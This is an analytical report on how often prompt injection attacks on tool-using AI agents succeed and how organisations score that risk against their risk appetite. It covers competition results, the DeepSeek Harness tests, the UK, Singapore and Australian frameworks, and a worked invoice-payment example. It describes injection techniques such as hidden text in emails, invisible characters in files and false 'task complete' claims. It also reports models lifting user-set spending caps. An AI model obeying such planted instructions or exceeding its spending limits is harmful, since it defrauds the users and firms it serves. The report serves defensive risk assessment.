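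In the Gray Swan competition, 464 participants attacked 13 models from late 2025 for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant would usually know neither. The bound does not cover attacks that develop over several exchanges, because the agent had to answer straight away.

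A small number of participants produced a disproportionate share of the successful attacks, so an organisation that expects a skilled attacker should assume a higher success rate than the average. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off, to make the comparison fair to models without one, so the rates may differ from those of the same products in normal use.

Because fixed tests become outdated, the organisers have repeated the competition with new scenarios. They held six rounds between the end of 2025 and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also helping to pay for a three-week contest in which people attack agents in software that companies deploy. The results should give a more useful estimate of likelihood, because most tests use simulated tools that leave out any checks a real product makes.

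### DeepSeek Harness: words and actions

A test by Tencent, the Chinese technology company, separates two kinds of success that most tests combine. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an August 2026 version of DeepSeek Harness, open-source software that runs the loop between a model and its tools. They connected it to the model deepseek-v4-flash and gave it six tools for reading content and eight dummy tools for actions such as sending email, running commands and transferring money. The dummy tools recorded each call without carrying it out.

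The researchers planted instructions in 16 kinds of content, including web pages, emails, spreadsheets and skills, which are reusable sets of directions for an agent. They presented each kind both as plain text and as a file, and combined each version with 35 attacker goals, making 1,120 cases. They ran each case once with the original instruction and once with each of 12 modified versions of it, for a total of 14,560 runs.

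Overall, 5.3% of the attacks fully succeeded, as scored by a language model. The rate was 35.7% for the three goals that required only a particular phrase in the agent's answer, and 2.5% for the 32 goals that required a sensitive tool call. The phrase goals made up less than a tenth of the runs but more than half of the successes, so the overall rate mostly reflects attacks that could do little damage.

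Of the four assistants in the supplier's invoice example, the text-only summariser is closest to the 35.7% rate, and the assistant that can make bank transfers is closest to 2.5%. Action goals are harder because the agent has to choose a tool and fill in the attacker's recipient or account, so the lower rate doesn't mean that adding tools makes an agent safer. The agent made sensitive calls in about 4.4% of all runs. Some of these had the wrong details, and a second, rule-based judge counted them as partial successes at most. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, the attacker fails but the company has still lost the money. The 35.7% rate is based on only three phrase goals, so other phrases might give a different result.

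The attacker's wording also affected the success rate. Text claiming that the user's task was already complete succeeded in 17.0% of plain-text runs, compared with 5.7% for the unmodified instruction. Plain-text tests alone would have missed the risk from instructions hidden in invisible characters. These never worked as plain text, but succeeded in 116 of 455 attempts (25.5%) when the researchers put them in a file, according to the rule-based judge.

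PromptArmor recorded a 49.5% success rate against a July version of what appears to be the same model, about twenty times the 2.5% Tencent recorded for sensitive tool calls. Tencent ran each of its prewritten attacks once per case, while PromptArmor designed its attacks to defeat leading models on long tasks. Tencent's figure is probably a fair guide to crude attacks copied from elsewhere, but too low for an attacker who has studied the agent.

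### The review of 100 agents

According to the headline of Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document", which sounds like an attack success rate of 89%. The article relies on Help Net Security's 3 June summary of the second-quarter 2026 edition of the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ).

AIRQ scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents on how many ways an attacker could reach them, how much damage they could do if compromised, and what defences they had. It placed 11% in "Fortified Leaders", a category for agents with high exposure and strong defences. The other agents may be poorly defended, but some may just be less exposed. AIRQ is evidence that many products combine broad access with weak protection, which affects how much damage an attack could do. The 11% should not go into an estimate of how often attacks succeed, because the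 article does not describe any test that gave the agents a hostile document and counted how many obeyed.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. If each attempt has a probability p of success, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

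P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 63% if each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, and 9.5% if each has a 0.1% chance. For an even chance of success, an attacker would need 69 attempts at the higher rate and 693 at the lower. A model that resists 99% of attacks can therefore still give poor protection to a payment system that anybody can write to, and raising resistance to 99.9% is a bigger improvement than it looks.

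The Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5 offers a check on the formula, because the testers measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

| Attempts | Measured success | Formula, starting from 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The formula is close at 10 attempts but greatly overestimates attackers' success at 100. It predicts that fewer than 1% of attackers would still be failing by then, but 37% were. In another Gray Swan test, a single attempt against Mythos Preview succeeded about 0.1% of the time. The formula would give 9.5% after 100 attempts, but the measured rate stayed near zero.

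### When attempts are not independent

The difference usually arises because some targets are much easier than others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one agent in 100 always obeys a certain injection and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, and sending the injection 100 times to an agent picked at random still has a 1% chance of success, because each agent responds the same way every time. With real agents, the same text can fail on one run and work on the next. But whenever p varies between targets, the average chance of a break-in over many attempts is lower than the formula gives for the average p.

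A large number of attempts can also include little variety. In the study that Zorz reported in November, an automated attacker produced thousands of working injections that relied on a few tricks. A thousand such attempts are closer to a handful of distinct ones, so a company that has withstood them has learned less about its defences than it might think.

An attacker who learns from failure succeeds more often than independent attempts would predict, because later attempts are better than the first. The Google DeepMind agents broke 13 of 100 scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, they would have been expected to break about 26 within 320 attempts, but they broke 34. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be partly luck, though we would expect it from cooperating attackers who had time to improve.

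The number of breaks in the public competition rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants as a whole neither ran out of ideas nor became much more effective. This does not show that attempts against a single target are independent, because the count combines hundreds of people working on 41 scenarios, and they could switch to an easier scenario whenever they got stuck.

Dependence also affects how losses spread between companies. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. In the earlier example, 1,000 assistants each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If each assistant belongs to a different company, is attacked once and fails independently of the others, one or two companies may well be compromised, but almost certainly not many. If either all the assistants fail or none do, there is a 99.9% chance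 that no company is compromised and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 are. Each company's own risk is the same in both cases, but the second is much more dangerous for an insurer covering all of them or a supplier whose product they share.

For a single company, the formula gives a reasonable first estimate when the attacker has only a few tries. Over hundreds of tries, it probably overstates the danger from someone who keeps sending variations of one text, and may understate the danger from someone who can test against a copy of the same agent. Many attackers can do that cheaply by subscribing to the same product and experimenting on their own account.

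### How often hostile text arrives

These rates matter to a company only once somebody sends it an injection. The evidence that people are planting injections comes largely from firms that sell protection against them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also documents injections found on the web. Google and Forcepoint had made similar finds, as the previous section noted.

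These findings show that some websites contain hostile text, but not how likely an agent is to encounter it. To estimate the risk, an assessor would need to know what share of the pages or messages an agent reads contain an injection, and how many of those injections call for actions the agent can take. For example, an instruction to make a cryptocurrency payment is harmless to an assistant without a wallet. Tech Times also quotes an 89% annual rise in "AI-enabled attacks", but that category is much broader than prompt injection, so the figure can't supply either number.

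The table uses an invented example to show how much depends on the missing number. It assumes that an assistant reads 50,000 messages a year and that attack attempts are independent. It gives the chance of at least one successful attack during the year for three shares of hostile messages and three attack success rates.

| Share of messages that are hostile | Hostile messages a year | Success rate 0.1% | Success rate 1% | Success rate 5% |
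|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| 1 in 500 | 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |

When the chance of each attack succeeding is small, receiving ten times as many hostile messages raises the risk about as much as using a model that fails ten times as often. Developers report the failure rate in system cards to two decimal places, but an assessor may only be able to guess the number of hostile messages to within a factor of ten or worse. The risk estimate multiplies the two, so it is no more precise than that guess.

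A company can estimate how often it encounters injections by searching its own mail and the pages its agent has visited. The count is probably too low, because detectors miss unfamiliar attacks, and someone has to check the results by hand for false alarms, such as newsletters about prompt injection.

An estimate that is good for ordinary mail can still be wrong for a company that an attacker has targeted. An agent that reads only documents written by its own staff may not encounter an injection for years. Cline's bug-sorting agent accepted text from any GitHub user, so a single attacker could choose how many attempts to make. For an agent like that, the number of attempts, n, depends on what the attacker hopes to gain and how many strange messages the company will receive before somebody notices. It hardly depends on the average number of injections on the web.

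## How do organisations score a risk and state their appetite for it?

A company that has estimated the chance of a successful injection still has to decide whether that chance is acceptable, given the harm that could follow. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 8 September 2026, describes a method that government teams can use. A team rates the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5, multiplies the two ratings, and compares the risk with the organisation's appetite before planning any protective measures.

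### The ratings

The table gives the toolkit's likelihood bands and two of its measures of impact.

| Rating | Likelihood | Financial loss | Downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare, under 5% | Under £10,000 | Under 1 hour |
| 2 | Unlikely, 5–20% | £10,000–£50,000 | 1–4 hours |
| 3 | Possible, 20–50% | £50,000–£200,000 | 4–8 hours |
| 4 | Likely, 50–80% | £200,000–£1 million | 8–24 hours |
| 5 | Almost certain, over 80% | Over £1 million | Over 24 hours |

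Suppose the manufacturing firm from the earlier example thinks there is a 10% chance that its payment assistant will send £300,000 to a fraudster. The likelihood is 2 and the impact is 4, so the risk score is 8 out of 25. The money bands suit some organisations better than others, because a £1 million loss could close a small firm but would barely affect a large bank.

Stolen data is harder to rate, because the bands do not cover the number or sensitivity of the records. The firm could estimate the cost in compensation and lost sales, or ask people who know the data to choose a rating. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table*, written for Australian government bodies, uses descriptions instead of sums of money. A breach of "a moderate volume of sensitive data" is moderate, extensive unauthorised access is major, and a breach with serious implications for national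 security, public safety and privacy is severe. The theft of one manufacturer's contracts would probably be moderate on the Australian scale, but catastrophic on the British one if it cost the firm more than £1 million in sales.

DSIT accepts that likelihood is hard to estimate for AI because there is little historical data. It advises teams to combine whatever records exist with tests of the model, expert judgement and trials in a safe environment.

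### Choices that change the score

The likelihood table does not give a time period, although the rating depends on one. The assistant in the earlier example receives ten hostile messages a year, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 0.8% over a month, 9.6% over a year and 26% over three years, which gives ratings of 1, 2 and 3. If a success would cost more than £1 million, the assistant scores 5, 10 or 15. A year is a sensible period for most purposes, but the team has to record the period it used so that its scores can be compared with those of other teams.

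The team also has to decide what to do when one attack could have several outcomes. DSIT allows it either to weight the outcomes and calculate an overall impact, or to use the highest impact. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a successful attack on a mail assistant. Nine in ten successes would cause a minor embarrassment, with an impact of 2, and one in ten a catastrophic theft, with an impact of 5. The weighted impact is

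0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3

and the likelihood rating is 3, so the score is 6.9. Using the highest impact gives 15. The first figure hides the theft among the embarrassments, while the second treats every successful attack as a catastrophe. It is clearer to score two separate risks. The embarrassment has a 27% chance and scores 3 × 2 = 6, and the theft has a 3% chance and scores 1 × 5 = 5.

Even a carefully calculated score discards a lot of information. A 4% chance of losing £500 million scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a 60% chance of losing £60,000 scores 4 × 3 = 12. The average loss is £20 million in the first case and £36,000 in the second, so the scores rank them in the wrong order. This happens because the top impact band has no upper limit and the lowest likelihood band includes both 4% and 0.004%. A company could switch to a model that resists a thousand times more attacks without changing its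 score. Such scores are good enough for sorting a long list of ordinary risks, but are a poor guide to rare disasters.

### Five levels of appetite

DSIT describes five levels of appetite for each of nine categories of risk, including financial, legal and security risk. It names prompt injection in the security category at every level.

| Appetite | Position on security risks such as prompt injection |
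|---|---|
| Averse | No tolerance for risks that cause loss or damage to government property, assets, information or people |
| Minimal | Minimal appetite, with stringent security measures |
| Cautious | Accepts limited risks to support business needs, with appropriate measures |
| Open | Cautiously accepts risks to support business needs, with appropriate measures |
| Eager | Willing to accept risks to support business needs, with appropriate measures |

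The last three are hard to tell apart. "Open" means cautious acceptance, so two sensible people could disagree about whether the same payment agent suits a cautious organisation or only an open one. DSIT calls defining appetite the most challenging part of the process and warns that teams will struggle to manage risks without "clearly defined and measurable levels". It presents its own wording as examples for organisations to adapt and replace.

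None of the security levels includes a number. DSIT supplies a workbook that calculates the score from the two ratings, but the guidance doesn't mention a limit built into the workbook. An organisation therefore has to choose the highest score it will accept. Risk software can compare scores with that limit automatically, but someone still has to set the scale. The default scale in ServiceNow's *Risk appetite fields on the Risk form* runs from 1 ("averse") to 5 ("hungry"), and each organisation can change it.

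A numerical limit is easier to judge as a probability. The next table converts such limits back into probabilities for an outcome with an impact of 5, such as a loss of more than £1 million.

| Highest score the organisation accepts | Chance of a catastrophic outcome it accepts |
|---|---|
| 4 or lower | None, however unlikely |
| 5 to 9 | Under 5% |
| 10 to 14 | Up to 20% |
| 15 to 19 | Up to 50% |
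| 20 to 24 | Up to 80% |

A limit of 10 out of 25 allows a one-in-five chance of losing more than £1 million. If the scoring period is one year, an organisation that ran such a system for five years would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one such loss, assuming the years were independent. An organisation that would accept a chance of one in 1,000 but not one in 50 cannot record that preference on this scale, because both fall in the lowest band. It needs finer bands or a separate rule for catastrophic outcomes.

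### Appetite and tolerance

In UK government bodies, the board decides how much risk to take. HM Treasury's *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the government's main guide to the subject, defines risk appetite as the nature and extent of the main risks that an organisation faces and "is willing to take to achieve its objectives".

The UK government's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021), a supplement to the Orange Book, separates appetite from tolerance. It defines appetite as the level of risk with which an organisation "aims to operate", and tolerance as the level with which it is "willing to operate". The wording is awkward because the Orange Book uses "willing" to define appetite. An older guide, the UK government's *Managing your risk appetite*, did not separate the two and defined appetite as the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to "accept, tolerate, or be exposed to".

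The government deleted the supplement in July 2026. According to the web page for HM Treasury's *Orange Book*, it was out of date and no longer fully reflected current thinking. The distinction is still useful, and DSIT continues to use both words. Suppose a firm aims for scores of 6 or below and will tolerate scores up to 10. If its mail assistant scores 8, the firm can keep using it while working to reduce the risk. If the assistant scores 12, the firm has to change it before continuing to use it, for instance by removing the sending tool. A firm with only one limit would have to respond to a score just over that limit in the same way as a score far above it.

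### Singapore and Australia

Other governments combine the two ratings differently, which can change the decision. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. An organisation rates impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, then sets a minimum for each rating, based on its appetite, instead of multiplying the two. Any risk that reaches both minimums needs explicit controls.

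The paper applies this to two imaginary agents at companies with different appetites. For a web research agent, the minimums are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and 10 of the 38 possible risks meet both, including prompt injection through malicious websites. For a coding agent at a more conservative company, both minimums are 3, and 25 of 48 risks meet both. Part of the difference comes from the coding agent's greater powers.

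Separate minimums for impact and likelihood can exclude a risk that is catastrophic but unlikely. If both minimums are 3, a moderate, possible risk (impact 3, likelihood 3) needs controls, but a catastrophic, unlikely one (impact 5, likelihood 2) does not. Multiplying the scores would rank the catastrophic risk higher, at 10 against 9. Khoo and colleagues use the minimums to decide which risks deserve a team's attention, and expect the team to judge separately whether the risk left after the controls is acceptable. But a risk excluded at the first step may never reach the second, so an organisation with a payment agent would be wise to keep every catastrophic outcome on the list.

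The Australian government's matrix, by contrast, gives more weight to consequence than to likelihood. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, an older policy page, rates each combination of five likelihood levels and five consequence levels as low, medium or high. A risk with a severe consequence is never rated low, even if it is rare. An unlikely but severe event is rated high and an almost certain but minor one medium, although both would score 10 in the British method.

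Under the Digital Transformation Agency's current guidance, *Inherent risk assessment*, a team that is unsure or divided should choose the higher rating. The highest rating in any category becomes the rating for the whole system, so an agent rated low in seven categories and high in one is rated high overall. If every risk is low, the assessment can end there with an official's approval, but a single medium or high rating leads to a full assessment. The agency requires government bodies to complete this process by 15 December 2026 for the AI uses its policy covers.

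The Australian definition of inherent risk is slightly unusual because it counts the standard controls an organisation already has. One body that routinely requires approval for every payment could count that approval in its inherent rating, while another might not. Their ratings would then differ even if they used identical agents, so anyone comparing the ratings needs to know which controls each body counted.

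### Severity scores for software flaws

Security staff may already have a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Both ratings for EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, were CVSS scores. The base score measures a flaw's severity and reflects how an attacker reaches it, whether the attack needs an account or help from a user, and how badly it could affect the system's data and operation. An organisation's risk also depends on whether it uses the software, what data and money the software can reach, and how many people are likely to attack it.

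A flaw's CVSS score can differ widely from the risk it poses to an organisation. Once Microsoft had patched EchoLeak, a company using Copilot faced little risk from it, but Microsoft's score stayed at 9.3. If a firm connects its public inbox to an agent that can pay any account, the danger comes from the firm's own design, and there may be no published flaw or CVSS score. CVSS has optional ratings that let an organisation adjust for current threats and its own circumstances, but the organisation has to supply that information itself.

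OWASP, the security non-profit, has a scoring system for agents called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which combines a CVSS score with ratings for features that can make the same flaw more dangerous, such as the agent's autonomy, tools and memory. This would help to distinguish a read-only assistant from one that pays invoices, even if both ran on the same model and followed the instructions in the same hostile email. The score doesn't measure how much money is in the firm's account or whether losing it would be acceptable.

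*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) applies a similar idea to 13 open-source agents. It scores each out of 100 based on its autonomy, most powerful tool, access to sensitive data, exposure to outsiders, memory and weaknesses in oversight. The average score was 53.5, and AutoGPT had the highest, at 71.0. Only one agent fell in the "high" band and none in the "critical" band, but seven had enough autonomy and powerful enough tools to be marked for priority review.

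A second scoring method ranked the agents in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean an identical order). Dutta and Moharir conclude that people still need to calibrate the boundaries between the bands. Such a score can help a company decide which of its agents to examine first, but the company must still judge when an agent is too risky.

### What is a typical appetite?

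"Most organisations' appetite" could mean what organisations write down, the numerical limits they use, or the risks they actually run. These can differ widely, and few organisations publish a numerical limit, so nobody can look up the average.

The clearest written position on prompt injection comes from the UK government. *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model from the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), sets the appetite for security risk at "averse" and calls this a common minimum across government. It sets the appetite for financial risk at "open", three levels higher. A payment agent that follows a fraudster's instructions creates both kinds of risk, so it has to meet the stricter position. CDDO also describes departments' approaches to AI assurance as inconsistent, so the reference model is better evidence of what the centre of government wants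 than of what departments do.

Taken literally, an averse position would rule out almost any agent that reads outside email and can do damage, because some risk of injection always remains. That would conflict with the Orange Book, in which HM Treasury warns that public bodies "cannot be risk averse and be successful". CDDO's detailed rule is looser. CDDO refuses to accept "unmitigated" prompt-injection risk, which seems to permit some risk after a department has taken protective measures, but it doesn't specify how much. It sets numerical minimums for other qualities, such as 95% accuracy on the main task for the most critical services, but no maximum attack success rate.

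Numbers are easier to find in templates than in board statements. A generative AI risk form on the website of Nikhef, the Dutch institute for subatomic physics, calls scores of 1–5 low, 6–10 medium, 11–15 high, 16–20 critical and 21–25 severe. An organisation that accepted only low and medium risks would have a limit of 10. The bands are less precise than they look, because multiplying two whole numbers from 1 to 5 can produce only 14 different scores, and 25 is the only one in the severe band. The bands are also a guide to choosing protective measures, and an organisation using the form could still accept a high risk that brought large benefits.

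Organisations' behaviour suggests a higher appetite for risk than these documents do. The AIRQ review described earlier found many agents with broad access and weak protection, and Cline let any GitHub user direct an agent that could run commands. But an organisation can run a risk without having decided to accept it. Cline recognised what its design allowed in a post-mortem, after the damage was done, which suggests that nobody had compared the risk with a limit beforehand.

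There is no agreed typical limit, so the fairest way to test whether prompt injection exceeds appetite is to state a limit and check how much the answer changes with a different one. A score of 20 would be too high for an organisation with a limit of 6, 10 or 15. At a score of 10, only the organisation with a limit of 6 would refuse.

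## Why does prompt injection score above appetite when tools are attached?

GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* gives prompt injection a score of 20 out of 25 for a fact-checking system that cannot send messages, pay anyone or delete anything. It applies the framework of Khoo and colleagues to the system, which GovTech staff built. The system's six agents break a statement into claims, search the web and an internal knowledge base for evidence, and judge whether each claim is true. They can read files and databases but have no permission to change them.

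### A read-only agent that scored 20

GovTech rated 35 risks for impact and likelihood, multiplied the two ratings, and kept the six that scored more than 9 (3 × 3).

| Risk | Impact × likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection through malicious websites | 4 × 5 | 20 |
| Prompt injection through tools that don't check their input | 4 × 5 | 20 |
| Unreliable information or websites | 5 × 4 | 20 |
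| Prompt injection through files or other data | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| A model with poor safety training, more open to injection and jailbreaking | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| Invented facts in the answer | 4 × 4 | 16 |

Four of the six risks above the threshold concern injection. Any threshold from 6 to 15 would have selected the same six, because none of the other 29 risks scored above 6. Injection typed in by the system's own users fell below the threshold, at 3 × 2 = 6.

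Like the minimums described earlier, the threshold of 9 selects risks for treatment and does not define appetite. GovTech gives no score for the risk that remains after treatment. Injection's score of 20 therefore means that it needed attention. GovTech did not conclude that the fact-checker was too dangerous to use, and the team planned to begin with small pilots.

Appetite influences where an organisation puts the threshold. GovTech's *For Governance Teams* suggests that a conservative organisation, such as a bank, should examine every risk with an impact of 4 or 5, as well as any risk with both ratings at 3 or more. A moderate one, such as an online shop, would examine only risks with both ratings at 3 or more. An aggressive one, such as a young start-up, would examine every risk with an impact of 5, and those with an impact of 4 if their likelihood is at least 3. Oddly, a catastrophic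 risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 would go on the start-up's list but not on the shop's, although the start-up is supposed to tolerate more risk.

GovTech's scale gives a likelihood of 5 to events that are almost certain to occur, and its description of that rating includes attacks that need only basic access, such as a public internet connection. Anyone can publish a web page, so an agent that reads the web will tend to get a 5 whether or not anybody is attacking it. The British scale reserves a 5 for probabilities above 80%, so a risk that scores 20 on GovTech's scale may not score 20 on the British one.

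A second assessment, of an agent with much stronger tools, has the same feature. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) scored the personal agent OpenClaw in a realistic hypothetical setting. A lone developer runs a booking website and lets the agent answer customers' emails, run commands and query the live database. A malicious customer emails an attachment containing hidden instructions to look up other customers' records and send them out.

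Van hamme and colleagues rate likelihood and impact as low, moderate or high, and combine the two into a score of up to 9. To steal the data, the attacker has to redirect the agent and then get the data out. They rate each step by the attacker's easiest route, and the harder step sets the likelihood of the whole attack. Both steps were easy in the default set-up, so the likelihood was high. Impact was also high, because of the regulatory consequences of disclosing customers' personal data, so the attack scored 9.

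The likelihood rating was based on the skill the attack requires, the customer's skill and the lack of effective controls. It did not include an estimate of how many customers would try the attack. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on expert judgement, and suggest that test results or operating records could improve the ratings.

Both assessments help to explain the high scores. An agent that reads messages from the public is easy to attack, which raises likelihood on scales like these, and tools that can reach valuable data or money raise impact. But such scales arguably measure exposure, and a company could be exposed for years without being attacked. The British scale is a fairer test because assessors must estimate a probability.

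### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose the manufacturing firm from the earlier example gives its assistant access to outside email and a tool that can pay any account. The firm has more than £1 million in the bank and has not capped payments below that amount. It scores risks over one year on the British scales and accepts scores up to 9. The limit of 9 is an assumption, chosen because it falls just inside the "medium" band on forms like Nikhef's.

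The worst outcome, a catastrophic payment, has an impact of 5. A likelihood of 1 gives a score of 5, which the firm accepts, but a likelihood of 2 gives 10, which is above its appetite. To stay at a likelihood of 1, the firm must keep the yearly chance of such a payment below 5%.

If every successful injection is catastrophic and the attempts are independent, the formula for repeated attempts gives the success rate the firm needs. With n hostile emails a year and a chance p that each one succeeds, the condition is

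1 − (1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05

which rearranges to

p < 1 − 0.95^(1/n)

| Hostile emails a year | Success rate must be below about |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 |
| 10 | 1 in 195 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,950 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 19,500 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 195,000 |

Few published results meet the standard for 100 emails. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that compares an agent's tool calls with limits drawn from the user's request and from past tasks. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three, the rate was at most 1.4%. At 1.4%, the firm's yearly chance of a successful attack would stay under 5% with three hostile emails but exceed it with four. At 16.5%, one hostile email would exceed it.

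Those tests used GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, so the same defence would probably do better with a current model. About 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Mythos Preview. At that rate, a firm could receive 51 hostile emails a year and stay within its risk appetite. That may be enough for a firm nobody has targeted, but an attacker could send that many in an afternoon.

The requirement is looser if the attempts are not independent. If an attacker sends 100 copies of one text and they all succeed or all fail, an attack success rate just under 5% meets it, and several leading models would pass.

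A firm would also find it hard to prove that its assistant meets the standard. To be 95% confident that attacks succeed less than once in 1,950 attempts, it would need to run about 5,800 test attacks and have none succeed. For once in 195,000, it would need about 584,000. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

### How much can one hostile email cost?

The calculation assumes that every success costs more than £1 million, which is pessimistic. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October. Fraudsters sent financial controllers invoices for around $88,000, posing as a cybersecurity company and as the founders or chief executives of the targeted firms. They faked earlier replies to make the emails look like part of a conversation, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.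 The emails also contained invisible text aimed at AI agents that summarise or act on email.

This is close to the invented example, but one payment of $88,000 falls in the British loss band of £50,000 to £200,000, which has an impact of only 3. The assistant would have to pay about fifteen such invoices before the loss reached £1 million. With an impact of 3 and a limit of 9, the firm could accept up to a 50% chance of such a loss each year. The next table shows how the requirement changes with the most the assistant can lose in a year, still assuming 100 independent hostile emails.

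| Most the assistant can lose | Impact | Highest acceptable likelihood | Success rate must be below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under £10,000 | 1 | Any | Any |
| £10,000–£50,000 | 2 | 4 (up to 80%) | 1 in 63 |
| £50,000–£200,000 | 3 | 3 (up to 50%) | 1 in 145 |
| £200,000–£1 million | 4 | 2 (up to 20%) | 1 in 449 |
| Over £1 million | 5 | 1 (under 5%) | 1 in 1,950 |

The firm can claim a lower impact only if the assistant cannot lose more than that impact allows. A limit of £9,000 on each payment does not justify an impact of 1 if the assistant can make 200 payments, and neither does a spending cap the assistant can raise. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten frontier models bypassed user-set policies and lifted spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

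A refund from the firm's bank would also lower the impact. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary, raises the question of who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an AI agent into paying, and argues that regulation has not caught up. Until the rules are clearer, a cautious firm would count the whole loss as its own.

### Two permitted methods, opposite decisions

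Most successful attacks would probably do less harm than the worst one, so the firm has to decide how to score a range of impacts. Suppose its assistant runs on a weak model and the yearly chance of a successful attack is between 50% and 80%, which scores 4 for likelihood. Of the successful attacks, 60% have an impact of 1, perhaps because the bank rejects the payment. Another 30% have an impact of 3 because the assistant pays one false invoice. The remaining 10% have an impact of 5 because it pays many false invoices.

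DSIT lets the firm weight the outcomes or use the highest. The weighted impact is

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 2

which gives a score of 4 × 2 = 8, within the limit of 9. Using the highest impact gives 4 × 5 = 20, more than twice the limit. The firm could approve the assistant or reject it without changing a single fact about it.

Calculating the average loss in pounds shows what is wrong with the 8. Take the smallest loss in each band, which is nothing for an impact of 1, £50,000 for a 3 and £1 million for a 5. The average loss from a successful attack is then at least

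0.6 × £0 + 0.3 × £50,000 + 0.1 × £1,000,000 = £115,000

A loss of that size has an impact of 3, but the weighted rank of 2 means a loss of £10,000 to £50,000. Averaging the ranks understates the loss because each one-point rise in rank represents a four- or fivefold rise in loss.

The score of 20 has the opposite fault, because it is based on counting every successful injection as a catastrophe. If the firm scores the catastrophe separately, as in the earlier mail assistant example, the chance of a catastrophe in a year is between 5% and 8%, which is a likelihood score of 2.

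| How the firm scores the attack | Score | Decision with a limit of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the impact ranks | 4 × 2 = 8 | Accept |
| Average the losses in pounds, then rank them | At least 4 × 3 = 12 | Reject |
| Use the highest impact | 4 × 5 = 20 | Reject |
| Score the catastrophe separately | 2 × 5 = 10 | Reject |

Only one method puts the assistant within the limit, and it is the hardest to defend. But separate scoring can also mislead if a team divides a risk too finely. For example, a 7% chance of catastrophe might consist of a 4% chance through false invoices and a 3% chance through stolen passwords. Scored separately, each part has a likelihood of 1 and a score of 5, so both pass, although the total chance of losing more than £1 million is still 7%. Outcomes of the same size should share one score, whatever route the attacker takes.

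DSIT also allows organisations to weight risk scores by how much each risk matters to them. A team running an internal system, for example, might give less weight to financial risk. The score then reflects the organisation's appetite before anyone compares the two, so a tolerant organisation can count its tolerance twice. A team should therefore settle its method before it knows the result, and also record the unweighted score.

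### What is wrong with multiplying ranks?

These difficulties also arise outside AI and the British toolkit. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) criticised matrices that sort risks by ratings for frequency and severity. He reported that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They could rate the smaller of two risks higher, and their categories were a poor basis for deciding where to spend money on protection. Cox also argued that nobody can rate severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, so two people may give opposite ratings to the same risk. The invoice assistant is an example, since its impact could be rated 2 or 5.

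Part of the problem is the numbers used for scoring. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that ranks only show order. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but it isn't twice as bad, so multiplying it by another number has no clear meaning. Krisper lists several ways to number five ranks, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16.

The choice of numbers can change which risk ranks first. With the usual numbers, a catastrophe rated "rare" scores 5 × 1 = 5, below a minor loss rated "possible", which scores 2 × 3 = 6. With the doubling numbers, the catastrophe scores 16 × 1 = 16 and the minor loss scores 2 × 4 = 8.

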